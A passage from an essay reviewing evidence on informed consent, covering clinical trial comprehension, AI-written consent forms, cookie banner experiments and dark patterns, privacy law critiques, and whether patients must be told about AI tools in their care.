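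Forgetting can't fully explain poor understanding, though. Delay made no clear difference to how well participants understood the other facts that Tam and colleagues examined, including randomisation and the right to withdraw. In an Italian study of consent to multiple sclerosis trials, participants could look up the answers in the form, yet the share of correct answers about benefits ranged from about 35% to 97%.

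The best evidence comes from a test given straight after reading, when people had little time to forget. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a trial of a drug to prevent strokes. Those who read the 21-page form that a drug company had used in the real trial answered 65.7% of the questions correctly on average, and only 31.1% of them could name the drug's most common risk. But they were not patients, and people with nothing at stake may read less carefully.

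Tests can also make people look better informed than they are. Participants scored lower on several facts when they had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that a patient saw how the fact applied to her, which Tam and colleagues count as part of understanding.

### People who feel informed

Outside research, organisations seldom test whether people understand what they sign. They ask people to confirm that they have read and understood the information, which amounts to asking them to rate their own understanding.

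In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) compared measured and self-rated understanding in Romania. They gave 275 adults an online description of a minor diagnostic procedure and asked eight questions about it. The average score was 6.81 out of 8, and participants rated their own understanding at 4.22 out of 5. As a group, they felt well informed and mostly were. But the correlation between score and self-rating was only 0.35, where 1 would be perfect, so a person's confidence was a poor guide to their score. The participants were online volunteers, mostly educated and urban, reading about an imaginary procedure, so real patients may well do worse.

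The gap was much wider among the Argentine arthritis patients, who had joined real trials. Of these, 51.4% rated their knowledge as high, but only 14.3% showed high knowledge when tested. People in the experiment by Emanuel and colleagues apparently couldn't tell when a worse form had left them knowing less. Whichever form they had read, 93–96% felt well informed, even though average scores differed by almost 14 percentage points between the best and worst forms.

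### Better forms and longer conversations

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 attempts to improve consent to research. Because the trials used different tests, the review expressed their results as standardised mean differences. A value of 0.5 means that the group given the improved consent process scored, on average, half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the improved group does better than about 69% of the comparison group.

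| Method | Attempts | Significant improvement | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved forms | 22 | 9 | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) |
| Longer discussions | 6 | 3 | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) |
| Video, audio and computer presentations | 16 | 5 | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) |
| Quizzes with feedback | 3 | 1 | not pooled |
| Other methods | 7 | 2 | not pooled |

The effect for improved forms looks implausibly large. It implies that the average reader of an improved form did better than about 96% of people who read the ordinary one. Most of the trials behind it used imaginary studies, and in the three that used real ones the effect was 0.57, with an interval that just included zero. The figure for longer discussions is also uncertain, because Nishimura and colleagues give it as 0.53 in their abstract but 1.03 in their results.

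They still consider discussion the most consistent remedy. In one real cancer trial with 230 patients, an extra telephone call from a nurse raised scores from 66% to 83%. A quiz produced a similar gain among 100 elderly volunteers, from 69% to 89%, but they could retake the same quiz up to three times, so part of the gain may come from practice.

The recent experiment by Emanuel and colleagues helps separate the effects of plain writing from those of brevity. They rewrote the 21-page form in simpler language, with tables of risks and a timeline of visits, cutting it to 14 pages. They also made a three-page version based on a template from the US drug regulator. Average scores were 79.3% for the 14-page form and 69.3% for the three-page form. The latter was not significantly better than the original's score. The two new versions used equally simple language, so the three-page form probably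 left out something readers needed. More of its readers asked for further details of the study's procedures.

A patient decision aid goes further than a form by setting out the options and their likely results side by side. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making and Informed Consent*, cite a review of 58 trials with 14,981 people considering planned surgery, in which aids and similar support improved knowledge and the quality of decisions. They also cite a review in which 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved comprehension, as did all three methods in which staff questioned patients or used "teach-back", where patients explain the information in their own words. However, Koliou and colleagues give no effect sizes, and we can't tell from the number of successful trials whether patients learned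 a lot or a little.

### Forms written by language models

Hospitals could use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rewrite thousands of forms cheaply. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality of Informed Consent Forms*, Ryu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked an old version of ChatGPT to write forms for seven plastic surgery procedures. The new forms had 81% fewer words than the professional society's forms, and readers needed about 10.5 years of American schooling to understand them instead of 13.6. The two sets did not differ significantly in overall quality, and neither gave any numerical risks.

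Some of the missing words were important. The society's form for breast reconstruction with a tissue expander warns that most expanders contain a magnet and that patients should not have an MRI scan until a surgeon removes the device. ChatGPT's list of risks omits this warning.

Language models can also add false information. Researchers at a Beijing hospital compared AI-written and doctor-written consent texts for 70 rheumatology patients in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent content for targeted therapies* (2026). Three specialists, who didn't know which texts came from doctors, gave the AI texts a median quality score of 60 and the doctors' texts 50. But 27.1% of the AI texts contained invented information, and none of the doctors' texts did. The AI texts were also slightly harder to read.

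None of this shows that patients understand AI-written forms better. Koliou and colleagues found no improvement in comprehension in any of the document studies they reviewed. In two randomised experiments, *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations for Insomnia and Nicotine Dependence* (2026) found that people felt they understood simplified explanations better, but self-ratings are a poor guide to comprehension, so this is weak evidence that they had learned more.

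### When consent is only partly informed

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think poor comprehension makes current consent practice in trials ethically questionable, if not plainly flawed. One defence of this practice is that consent does more than ensure people are informed. Modern research consent goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trial of doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. Those prisoners needed the power to refuse far more than a clearer explanation. A rule against experimenting on people without their agreement protects them from force even if they never understand what a placebo is. It also gives them grounds for complaint if someone lied to get their agreement. This fits Manson and O'Neill's view that consent waives particular claims and leaves a person's other protections in place.

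A signature protects people against pressure only if they know that they can refuse, so the quarter of participants who didn't know that they could withdraw are more worrying than the half who didn't understand randomisation. In a study of a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. In an American arthritis trial, 10% thought that their own doctor would mind if they dropped out.

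### Without a clinician to ask

These percentages can't be applied to job applicants or borrowers, who need to understand different facts. Some of the findings probably carry over, because they concern how people take in any written information. A lender learns little from a ticked box that reads "I have read and understood". Being short is unlikely to make a one-line mention of AI, like the one in Ben's terms, sufficient. There may also be an equivalent of the therapeutic misconception. Ben might know that a model assessed him and still assume that its purpose was to find a loan that suited him.

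The biggest difference is that Petra has a doctor who can answer her questions and is supposed to act in her interest, while Anna has only an email and a link to another firm's privacy policy. A doctor can also notice that a patient looks confused, and conversation can supply facts that a form omits. Norvill and colleagues include an American study of consultations about gallbladder and hernia operations. Clinicians in that study covered only about a third of what was on the digital consent form but raised at least 20 points that were not on it.

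A company with 10,000 applicants can't telephone them all, but it could ask each of them two or three questions about the assessment before it starts, and explain again to anyone who gets them wrong. It could also provide a chatbot, for which there is some encouraging medical evidence. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, including a randomised trial in which patients understood a procedure's risks better with AI assistance than when a physician led the consent process. But patients may still want a person. In a British experiment that Koliou and colleagues describe, 87.6% of people judged consent valid when AI had supported it, but only 59.5% were satisfied with the exchange. Satisfaction was above 93% when the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or a surgeon. An employer's chatbot would have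 a further weakness, because an employer, unlike a doctor, has no duty to put Anna's interests first.

Understanding the email better would not have helped Anna much, because it left out what mattered most. No ethics committee had reviewed it. In a clinical trial, a committee reviews the consent form before any patient sees it and can ask the researchers to change it.

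## What do people do when websites ask for consent?

The email that invited Anna to her video interview linked to the partner firm's privacy policy. She probably didn't open it, because most people agree to such documents without reading them. Websites ask for consent far more often than employers or lenders do, so researchers have had many chances to observe how people respond and test how the design of the request changes their answers. These requests are for data consent, usually to tracking for advertising, so the results bear on decision consent only indirectly.

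### Unread policies

McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), calculated how long it would take an American to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every website she visited. Policies on the 75 most popular sites were typically about 2,500 words long, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all those policies would take 244 hours a year (with low and high estimates of 181 and 304), or 40 minutes a day, more than half the time people then spent online.

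The number of sites is the least certain part of the calculation. McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly counts, and they scaled these up in a way that treats about 70% of each month's sites as new. That may be too many, but halving the number of sites would still leave about 120 hours. The figures are also old, and some later policies are much longer.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network called NameDrop. A "quick join" option let them accept the privacy policy without seeing it, and 74% chose it. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would take about half an hour to read. Everyone had to view the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Under the terms, NameDrop would share data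 with employers and the US National Security Agency, and users would give up their first-born child as payment for the service. Of the students, 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, using terms that required users to give up a kidney instead of a child. Of the participants, 83.4% agreed to the terms. The 7,727-word privacy policy contained a more realistic clause, which said that NameDrop might share data with firms that assess people's eligibility, and that this could affect their chances of a job or a bank loan. In all, 91.4% of participants accepted the policy, most of them without opening it.

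The researchers counted people as having missed a clause if they didn't mention it when asked about their concerns, so some participants may have noticed the kidney clause but not taken it seriously. They believed they were trying out a site before its launch, and no court would enforce such a term. But half the participants spent less than 32 seconds on the terms, so most of them can't have read far.

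People also misreport what they do. In the later experiment, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, but only 48.4% said they skip policies often or sometimes. Many seemed to know they ought to read policies. They complained that policies were long and confusing and made joining slower.

Plainer writing would help with the confusion. In *Senseful Consense*, Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026) rewrote the consent texts of 200 websites, lowering the reading level from college graduate to American seventh grade (about age 12). Their rewriting could not restore information that a website had left out.

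### An experiment with real browsing

Most people now encounter requests for consent as cookie banners. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep the site working, for example by remembering a login, while others let advertisers track the visitor from site to site. A banner asks for permission to use the cookies that the site doesn't need in order to work.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) report the most informative experiment on these banners in *Designing Consent*. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension. The extension showed its own banner on websites, replacing any existing one, and passed the person's choice on to the site where technically possible, so the choices had real consequences. The 563 people in the final sample first visited 20 assigned sites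 and then browsed as usual for a week.

The extension picked one of six banners at random for each new site. The neutral banner showed three buttons in matching colours, for settings, accepting all cookies and rejecting all cookies. Two others left out either the "reject all" or the "accept all" button, so anyone who wanted that option had to look for it under settings. This is obstruction, a design that makes one option harder to reach. The remaining three changed only the order or the colours. The table's first row gives the share of choices under the neutral banner, and the other rows give the change from it in percentage points.

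| Banner | Accept all, assigned sites | Accept all, usual browsing | Reject all, assigned sites | Reject all, usual browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65% | 61% | 24% | 14% |
| No "reject all" button | +8.3 | +5.4 | −17.8 | −9.4 |
| No "accept all" button | −46.4 | −42.7 | +19.3 | +8.6 |
| "Accept all" at the top | no clear change | +3.8 | no clear change | no clear change |
| "Accept all" at the top, other buttons grey | +3.5 | +3.1 | no clear change | no clear change |
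| "Reject all" at the top | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | +2.0 |

The introduction to *Designing Consent* gives the figures 17.8 and 9.4 as percentages, but they are percentage points. On the assigned sites, hiding the "reject all" button cut refusals from 24% to about 6%, a drop of roughly three quarters. In usual browsing, refusals fell from 14% to about 5%. Fewer than half of the refusals lost on the assigned sites turned into full acceptance. In the other cases, people closed the banner or accepted only some kinds of cookie.

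Going through the settings took about four extra seconds. Either this delay stopped most people from refusing, or they didn't realise that they could still refuse there. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Acceptance also fell sharply when the "accept all" button was missing. Order and colour had little effect by comparison.

During their usual browsing, people closed 22% of the neutral banners without picking an option, and they did this more often as the week went on. When asked what closing a banner did, 52.2% said it rejected cookies and 21.7% said it accepted them. (A later passage in the paper swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) On most American websites, closing the banner leaves tracking on, which means many people were tracked after they thought they had refused.

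Farronato and colleagues then estimated what different rules would be worth to users. They modeled people's choices and converted the results into dollars by valuing people's time according to their household income. The best banner in the model had no obstruction, accepted cookies when people closed it, and made sure they knew this. Replacing it with a single choice in the browser, applied to every site, would be worth another $3.70 a week to the average user. In a survey, 62.4% of participants said they would prefer such a tool, and 13.4% preferred to choose site by site.

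Nearly all of this gain is saved time. People spent about seven seconds on each neutral banner and visited 53 sites a week. The best banner would match the browser setting only if people spent about 0.6 seconds on it. The model also assumes that the browser would present its one question fairly, that nobody would ignore it, and that people's choices show what is good for them. The $3.70 estimate is therefore stronger evidence that banners waste time than that a browser setting would make consent more informed.

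No single default suits all users, either. The model sorts them into 45% who mostly like to accept, 18% who strongly prefer to reject and 37% who vary their choices. A default of acceptance is slightly better on average, but it costs the 18% who prefer to reject about a dollar a week compared with a default of rejection.

### Smaller and larger experiments

Earlier research suggested that obstruction had a bigger effect. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (*Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, 2020) also added banners to people's browsers, and found that removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22–23 percentage points. Showing more detailed options on that page lowered consent by 8–20 points. But they had only 40 participants, so the 5–8 point rise in acceptance that Farronato and colleagues measured is probably a better guide to the effect's size, at least for Americans.

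In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) recorded the behaviour of 82,890 visitors to a single German shopping website, which most visitors left within ten seconds. A banner in the bottom left corner got a response from 37.1% of visitors, and a bar across the top got one from 2.9%. These percentages are of all visitors, including the many who ignored the banner.

In their second experiment, with 36,530 of these visitors, some banners listed kinds of cookie or individual companies, each with a tick-box. When the boxes were already ticked, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of those on computers accepted everything. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% did. Appearance mattered more here than in the American experiment. On banners with no option to refuse, 50.8% of mobile visitors clicked a highlighted "accept" button, compared with 39.2% when "accept" was a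 plain text link.

The experiments consistently found that obstruction and pre-ticked boxes change what people do. Their results on colour differ, perhaps because a text link is harder to notice than a grey button.

### Manipulative banners and withdrawing consent

A dark pattern is an interface that steers people against their own interests. Such patterns are common even in Europe, where data protection law sets stricter conditions for consent. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites that used one of the five leading consent tools, and only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers drew from European law.

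More recent figures are not much better. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, used a program to visit 14,000 websites during 2025 and found about 1,960 banners. Of the 838 banners in the European part of the sample, 61% made refusing take more clicks than accepting or gave no way to refuse. On 44% of these sites, cookies were already in place before the visitor had chosen anything. The program's counts need some caution because it recorded no banners with a highlighted "accept" button, although Singh and colleagues elsewhere link two popular consent tools to that design.

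Withdrawing consent is often harder than giving it. Singh and colleagues found no way to withdraw on 42% of the European sites with banners, and they classed withdrawal as hard on 57% of the rest. They defined "hard" broadly, to include any banner whose first page doesn't mention that people can change their minds. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, 2024) studied 200 of the world's most popular websites and found that only 2.48% offered no way to withdraw, though 20.5% made withdrawing more work than accepting. The most popular sites may be more likely to offer a way to withdraw. Singh and colleagues may also have missed some ways to withdraw, because they relied on a program that looked for particular words and icons.

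More worryingly, Kancherla found that cookies stayed in the browser on 57.5% of the sites after people withdrew consent. Of 281 sites that used the advertising industry's shared system for recording consent, 101 did not tell other companies about the withdrawal, even though they had told them about the original consent. Visitors can't see any of this, so if Anna withdrew her consent, she would have no way of knowing whether the insurance company had told the partner firm.

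### Solove's case against managing your own privacy

According to the American law professor Daniel Solove, better banners would not solve everything. Under the usual legal approach, organisations tell people how their data will be used and leave them to weigh the harms and benefits. Solove calls this "privacy self-management". In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argues that it cannot give even careful, well-informed people meaningful control.

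Solove's simplest reason is that a person could perhaps manage her privacy with a few organisations, but not with the hundreds or thousands that hold data about her. Another is aggregation. She may sensibly disclose harmless facts separately, and a company may later combine them to infer something she would never have disclosed. She can't weigh that risk when she agrees, because it depends on what else companies will collect and how they will analyse it. The benefit of agreeing is also immediate, whereas the harm may come years later and be hard to trace. Solove calls this a dilemma because the obvious alternative, banning harmful uses of data, would overrule people who would gladly have agreed to them.

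A single browser setting would reduce the number of consent decisions, but a person who chose "accept all" once would know no more about how companies might combine her data than someone who clicked it on a thousand sites.

In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove argues that most privacy consent is a fiction, whether the law infers it from silence or requires an express yes. He suggests that the law should keep consent but treat most of it as "murky", between valid and worthless. Murky consent would give an organisation only a weak and limited permission, which could later be held invalid. The organisation would have to ask for consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk.

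If Anna's tick-box counted as murky consent, it would let the company store her CV, which any applicant would expect, but it would be poor grounds for letting the partner firm train its next model on her recording. Solove's proposal resembles Miller and Wertheimer's fair-transaction account, but he is more sceptical that saying yes has much effect.

Even if the duties protect people, the click still gives the minority who object a chance to say no, as long as the organisation doesn't hide the button. A practical difficulty is that a company could not be sure how far its permission extended until a court or regulator had decided what its users reasonably expected.

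### When most people would have agreed anyway

High acceptance rates are weak evidence that cookie banners manipulate people, though critics often cite them. When the neutral banner showed every option plainly, people still accepted all cookies 61–65% of the time, and hiding the "reject all" button added only 5–8 percentage points. So roughly nine in ten of the acceptances under the manipulative banner would have happened anyway. People also gave understandable reasons for accepting, most often that they trusted the website (38.6%), that it was easier (21.9%) or that it would make the site work well (17.6%).

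People may not think carefully about their choice even when the design is neutral. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, told 228 people that they were judging the look of eight news websites. Each site first displayed a consent request that mentioned no benefit from agreeing, and people who refused got access to the same page. Most people agreed to every request, whether or not the design pushed them to. When asked how much they had thought about their decisions, they gave an average of 21 on a scale from 0 to 100.

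Graßl and colleagues regard refusal as the rational choice in this set-up. That is a little too strong, because participants may have already believed that sites work better with cookies. Such a belief is a weaker explanation for the low deliberation score, which suggests that many people agree out of habit. In a second experiment with 255 people, making it harder to agree or preselecting the privacy-friendly option moved many of them towards refusing, so their preferences were probably not very firm.

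Acceptance rates depend partly on how the question is asked, and it is unclear what a neutral design would be. Farronato and colleagues' banner lets people accept everything in one click. The empty tick-boxes on the German site also hid nothing, but accepting took more work than ignoring the banner, and almost nobody accepted everything. Apple's request for permission to track people across apps is worded to discourage sharing, and it had an acceptance rate of around 44% in 2024, according to figures that Farronato and colleagues cite.

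How many objectors manage to refuse is a more useful measure than the overall acceptance rate. Hiding the refuse button barely changes the acceptance rate, but it stops most of the minority who would have used it. If 95% of Ben's fellow borrowers accepted assessment by AI, the other 5% could be everyone who objected, or only the objectors who found out how to refuse.

### From cookie banners to loans and jobs

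Ben borrows money for a van once every few years, whereas cookie banners appear dozens of times a week and each matters little. Some of the findings depend on how often people are asked. Reading the terms of a single lender takes ten minutes or half an hour, not 244 hours, and the difference between 11% and 24% interest on £6,000 is about £780 a year at first. Reading would be well worth Ben's time if he could learn from the terms how to get the lower rate. A single setting for all lenders would save him almost no time, because he borrows so rarely.

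Fatigue should matter less to Ben too, though the evidence on fatigue is mixed. Farronato and colleagues showed half of their participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Perhaps the habit of clicking "accept" comes from years of seeing banners and not from the last few. If so, Ben may bring that habit to the lender's website.

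Anna has more reason than a casual web user to read each policy, but the number of policies is a problem for her too. A graduate who applies to fifty employers would need more than eight hours to read fifty policies at ten minutes each, on top of writing the applications.

Obstruction probably still affects consent when the stakes are higher, but in a different way. Four seconds of extra effort would hardly deter Ben if he knew that £780 depended on it. But he could still miss a hidden option if he didn't know to look for one, however high the stakes. Higher stakes also don't guarantee that people understand what they read, as the patients and volunteers in clinical trials showed.

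People asked to consent to the use of AI will probably also be confused about what happens if they don't answer. More than half of the participants in the American experiment were wrong about what closing a banner did, even though they had seen many banners before. Anna has much less experience with AI interviews. If an employer let her choose between software and a recruiter and she skipped the question, she could easily guess wrong about which she would get, so the employer would have to tell her.

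The failures that Kancherla found after people withdrew consent happened because organisations did not act on people's answers or pass them on, not because of how much attention people paid or how often they were asked. A lender or an employer could fail in the same way.

A rare decision, such as applying for a loan, can also depend on the consent people give to websites every day. The NameDrop policy warned that its data might affect people's chances of a job or a loan, and Pasquale's imagined lender used browsing histories and music playlists. Ben's careful reading of a lender's terms would come too late if the model already drew on data he had given away in hundreds of careless clicks. This is Solove's aggregation problem, and the strongest reason not to treat a loan as a separate, well-considered choice.

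Someone who rejects cookies can usually still read the page, although 8% of the European banners that Singh and colleagues found appeared to charge people for refusing. Anna can avoid the software only by giving up her application, so experiments with banners can't predict how many applicants would refuse under those conditions, or how many would like to.

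## Must a patient be told about an AI tool, or asked?

Petra could not refuse the AI tool that marked her scan, because nobody told her about it. Medicine has long-standing rules about what doctors must disclose before a patient consents. But courts developed these rules mainly for the risks of operations and drugs, and a tool that analyzes a scan does nothing to the patient's body.

### The legal test of materiality

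A doctor who recommends a treatment must disclose the facts that are material to the patient's decision. The leading American case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a surgeon had not told a 19-year-old with back pain that an operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding whether to forgo the treatment (quoted in Gerke and Simon, 2025, *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies*). Roughly half of American states use a similar test, and the others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

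The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). An obstetrician had not warned Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. This happened, and her son suffered severe disabilities. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would consider it significant. Doctors must also explain reasonable alternatives.

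Both tests mainly concern what a treatment might do to the patient, and much less how the doctor arrived at the advice. Gerke and Simon conclude that, with a few exceptions, American doctors have no duty under consent law to disclose that AI helped form a recommendation. Gerke points out in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there is little case law, and that one exception may be when a patient asks directly. Koliou and colleagues report that, according to legal analyses from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, existing consent law will probably be adequate for AI, though doctors may have to disclose more while a tool is experimental.

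Petra's biopsy shows how the test might work. If the radiologist would have noticed the nodule anyway, the AI tool made no difference to the advice. If he noticed it only because the tool marked it, Petra might want to know how often the tool marks harmless spots before she agrees to the biopsy. But her doctor could tell her how likely the nodule is to be cancer, without mentioning AI, as long as there are good grounds for the estimate. The tool becomes material mainly when those grounds are missing. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) cites a similar view from the American law professor I. Glenn Cohen, who observes that the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when a doctor lacks good reason to believe the AI's recommendation.

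Under *Montgomery*, Petra could strengthen her claim to be told by saying beforehand that she distrusts AI. But neither test helps her with the urgency score. Nobody asked her to accept or refuse her place in the queue, so she had no decision to which the score could be material.

### What patients say they want

The legal test depends on what reasonable patients care about, and in surveys most say they want to be told about AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) summarises an article in the medical journal JAMA by Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu, who cite several American surveys. In those surveys, 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

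*Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (McGhee, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of the patients most like Petra, 226 people about to have CT or MRI scans at a hospital in Alabama. 90% wanted to know if AI was applied to their images, and 91% thought patients should have the right to opt out even if doctors believed the AI was helpful. Yet 71% would want AI used if there were strong evidence that it improved care, and 86% would want it if it could find diseases a doctor would miss. So most of those who wanted a right to opt out did not expect to use it to refuse a tool that had been shown to improve care. McGhee and colleagues did not record how many people declined to take part, and two-thirds of participants said they knew little or nothing about AI in medicine.

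*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) found more support for telling patients about AI than for letting them opt out. The survey was completed by 21 members of patient advisory councils at a large American hospital network. On average, they gave 4.48 out of 5 to the statement that all patients should be informed about AI, but only 3.33 to having an option to opt out. Nearly all of them were white and most had degrees, and as hospital advisers they may trust hospitals more than other patients do.

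Some patients don't want to know. One man in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," and compared his doctor to a plumber. Another wanted to know when AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026) interviewed seven members of the public and six clinicians in Northern Ireland about tools like Petra's and found the same division. Some thought hospitals needed explicit consent, and others were content to trust the clinician.

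Patients who want information often want to know more than that AI was involved. For *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Minteer and colleagues ran online focus groups with 42 American patients in late 2022. Two-thirds said it was important to be told about every use of AI in their care. Participants asked who made the tool, how accurate it was and whether its makers had tested it on people like them. Hospitals don't seem to be answering such questions well. According to a Pew figure in eMarketer's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI in their care*, only 22% of people who say their doctor has used AI have a strong understanding of how it was used.

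People can say in a survey that they want to be informed without having to give anything up. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, made the choice a little more realistic by asking 3,030 people in Germany to rate imaginary hospital systems that differed in several ways at once. A system's reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in the ratings, and whether anyone could trace how it reached its results explained up to 4%. This suggests that people care more about whether a tool works than about whether it can be explained, though being able to explain a tool isn't the same as telling patients it is being used.

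### What changes when they are told

In experiments, people trust a doctor less when they learn that the doctor uses AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* tested this with 1,276 adults, who rated a fictional physician. Their willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 points when the description didn't mention AI, 3.16 when the physician used AI for diagnosis, 3.15 for treatment and 3.32 for administration. They also rated the physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic whenever the description mentioned AI. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three uses, so people may have been reacting to the word "AI" more than to what the tool did. If so, a one-line notice could put patients off a doctor without telling them anything useful.

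Lower trust doesn't necessarily make people reject the doctor's advice. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) gave 1,185 American adults six imaginary medical decisions, one of them a lung biopsy after a suspicious chest X-ray. The advice came at random from a doctor alone, a doctor with AI, or a doctor with a simple risk calculator. The odds of trust (the number of people who trusted the advice for each person who did not) were 41% lower for a doctor with AI, and 35% higher for a doctor alone, than for a doctor with the calculator. The odds for a doctor with AI were therefore less than half those for a doctor alone.

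The odds that people said they would follow the advice were only 16% lower with AI than with the calculator. They were 12% lower with a doctor alone than with the calculator, although that difference could be due to chance. Adding AI to a doctor therefore made almost no difference, and the medical condition mattered far more. These results may depend partly on how the researchers introduced AI, since they told everyone beforehand that it "cannot always explain the rules" behind a prediction.

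Disclosure can also make patients think less of something they would otherwise prefer. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* criticizes the JAMA article but accepts its evidence that patients found messages drafted by AI more empathetic than those written by physicians, yet rated the same messages significantly lower once they knew AI was involved. A patient may reasonably value a kind message less if her doctor did not write it, so the lower ratings aren't necessarily a mistake, though they could be taken as a reason not to tell patients.

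All of this concerns attitudes and intentions. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, another experiment with imaginary appointments, warns that preferences in online surveys may not match what people do. *Consent All the Way Down* points out that there is almost no evidence on how often patients opt out when a hospital lets them. The experiments with cookie banners suggest that the rate will depend heavily on how hospitals present the choice.

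### Is an AI tool like an ECG reader?

Doctors have used decision aids for decades without discussing them with patients. Mello, Char and Xu give the example of machines that automatically interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. If Petra's doctor needn't mention these machines, it is not obvious why he should mention software that marks a scan.

Stein and colleagues think AI tools differ from older devices because they are harder to explain and the evidence that they help is inconsistent. AI tools also usually prompt clinicians to act, and hospitals push their results to clinicians who have not asked for them. The last two points don't distinguish AI from older devices very well, because an ECG machine also prints its interpretation whether or not the doctor wants it. The first two are more persuasive, but they apply to some AI tools much more than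 to others. Petra's tool resembles an ECG reader if it has a good record and the radiologist can check each mark against the image. A risk score that nobody can check does not, even if the same company sells both.

### Four arguments for a duty to tell

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors do nothing wrong by keeping quiet about AI that supports their decisions, and rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose it. Hatherley doesn't deny that telling patients might be better, and discusses only tools that stop learning once they are in use.

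One argument for telling patients is that AI tools are risky. Hackers could feed them manipulated images, their accuracy can drop in a new hospital, and some work less well for patients from certain ethnic backgrounds. Hatherley replies that manipulated images are easy to detect and mostly useful for insurance fraud, and that a tool with serious faults should have a very narrow role or not be used at all. Hatherley also argues that doctors don't warn patients about their own biases, so demanding warnings about a tool's biases would be a double standard.

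These replies are more convincing for bad tools than for good ones. Doctors routinely explain the remaining risks of well-tested drugs, so they might also have to explain those of a well-tested AI tool if the risks were large enough. The comparison with doctors' biases is also imperfect, because a hospital can measure how often a tool is wrong for different groups of patients and tell them, but it rarely has such figures for an individual doctor.

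Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse any involvement of AI in their diagnosis, because they are entitled to act on rational concerns about the future of society. Patients can't use that right unless they are told about the AI. Hatherley answers that people have rational concerns about many things in healthcare, including the way insurers manage it, and cannot refuse them all. Hospitals would also have to maintain a second set of equipment without AI. That is a good objection to a general right to care without AI, but a weaker objection to telling patients that AI is used, which requires no extra equipment and would let a patient who strongly objects look for another hospital.

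The materiality argument, which Hatherley attributes to Jessica Findley and colleagues, is that a fact is material if it would change a substantial number of patients' decisions. Hatherley raises four objections:

- AI plays the same role as other influences that doctors don't disclose. Cohen's examples include vague memories of a medical school lecture and the last 30 patients the doctor saw.
- Patients' reactions can't settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but doctors would have no duty to disclose their sexuality.
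- There was no evidence that people avoid doctors who use AI, as opposed to avoiding AI itself.
- A reasonable patient would not share an irrational dislike of algorithms.

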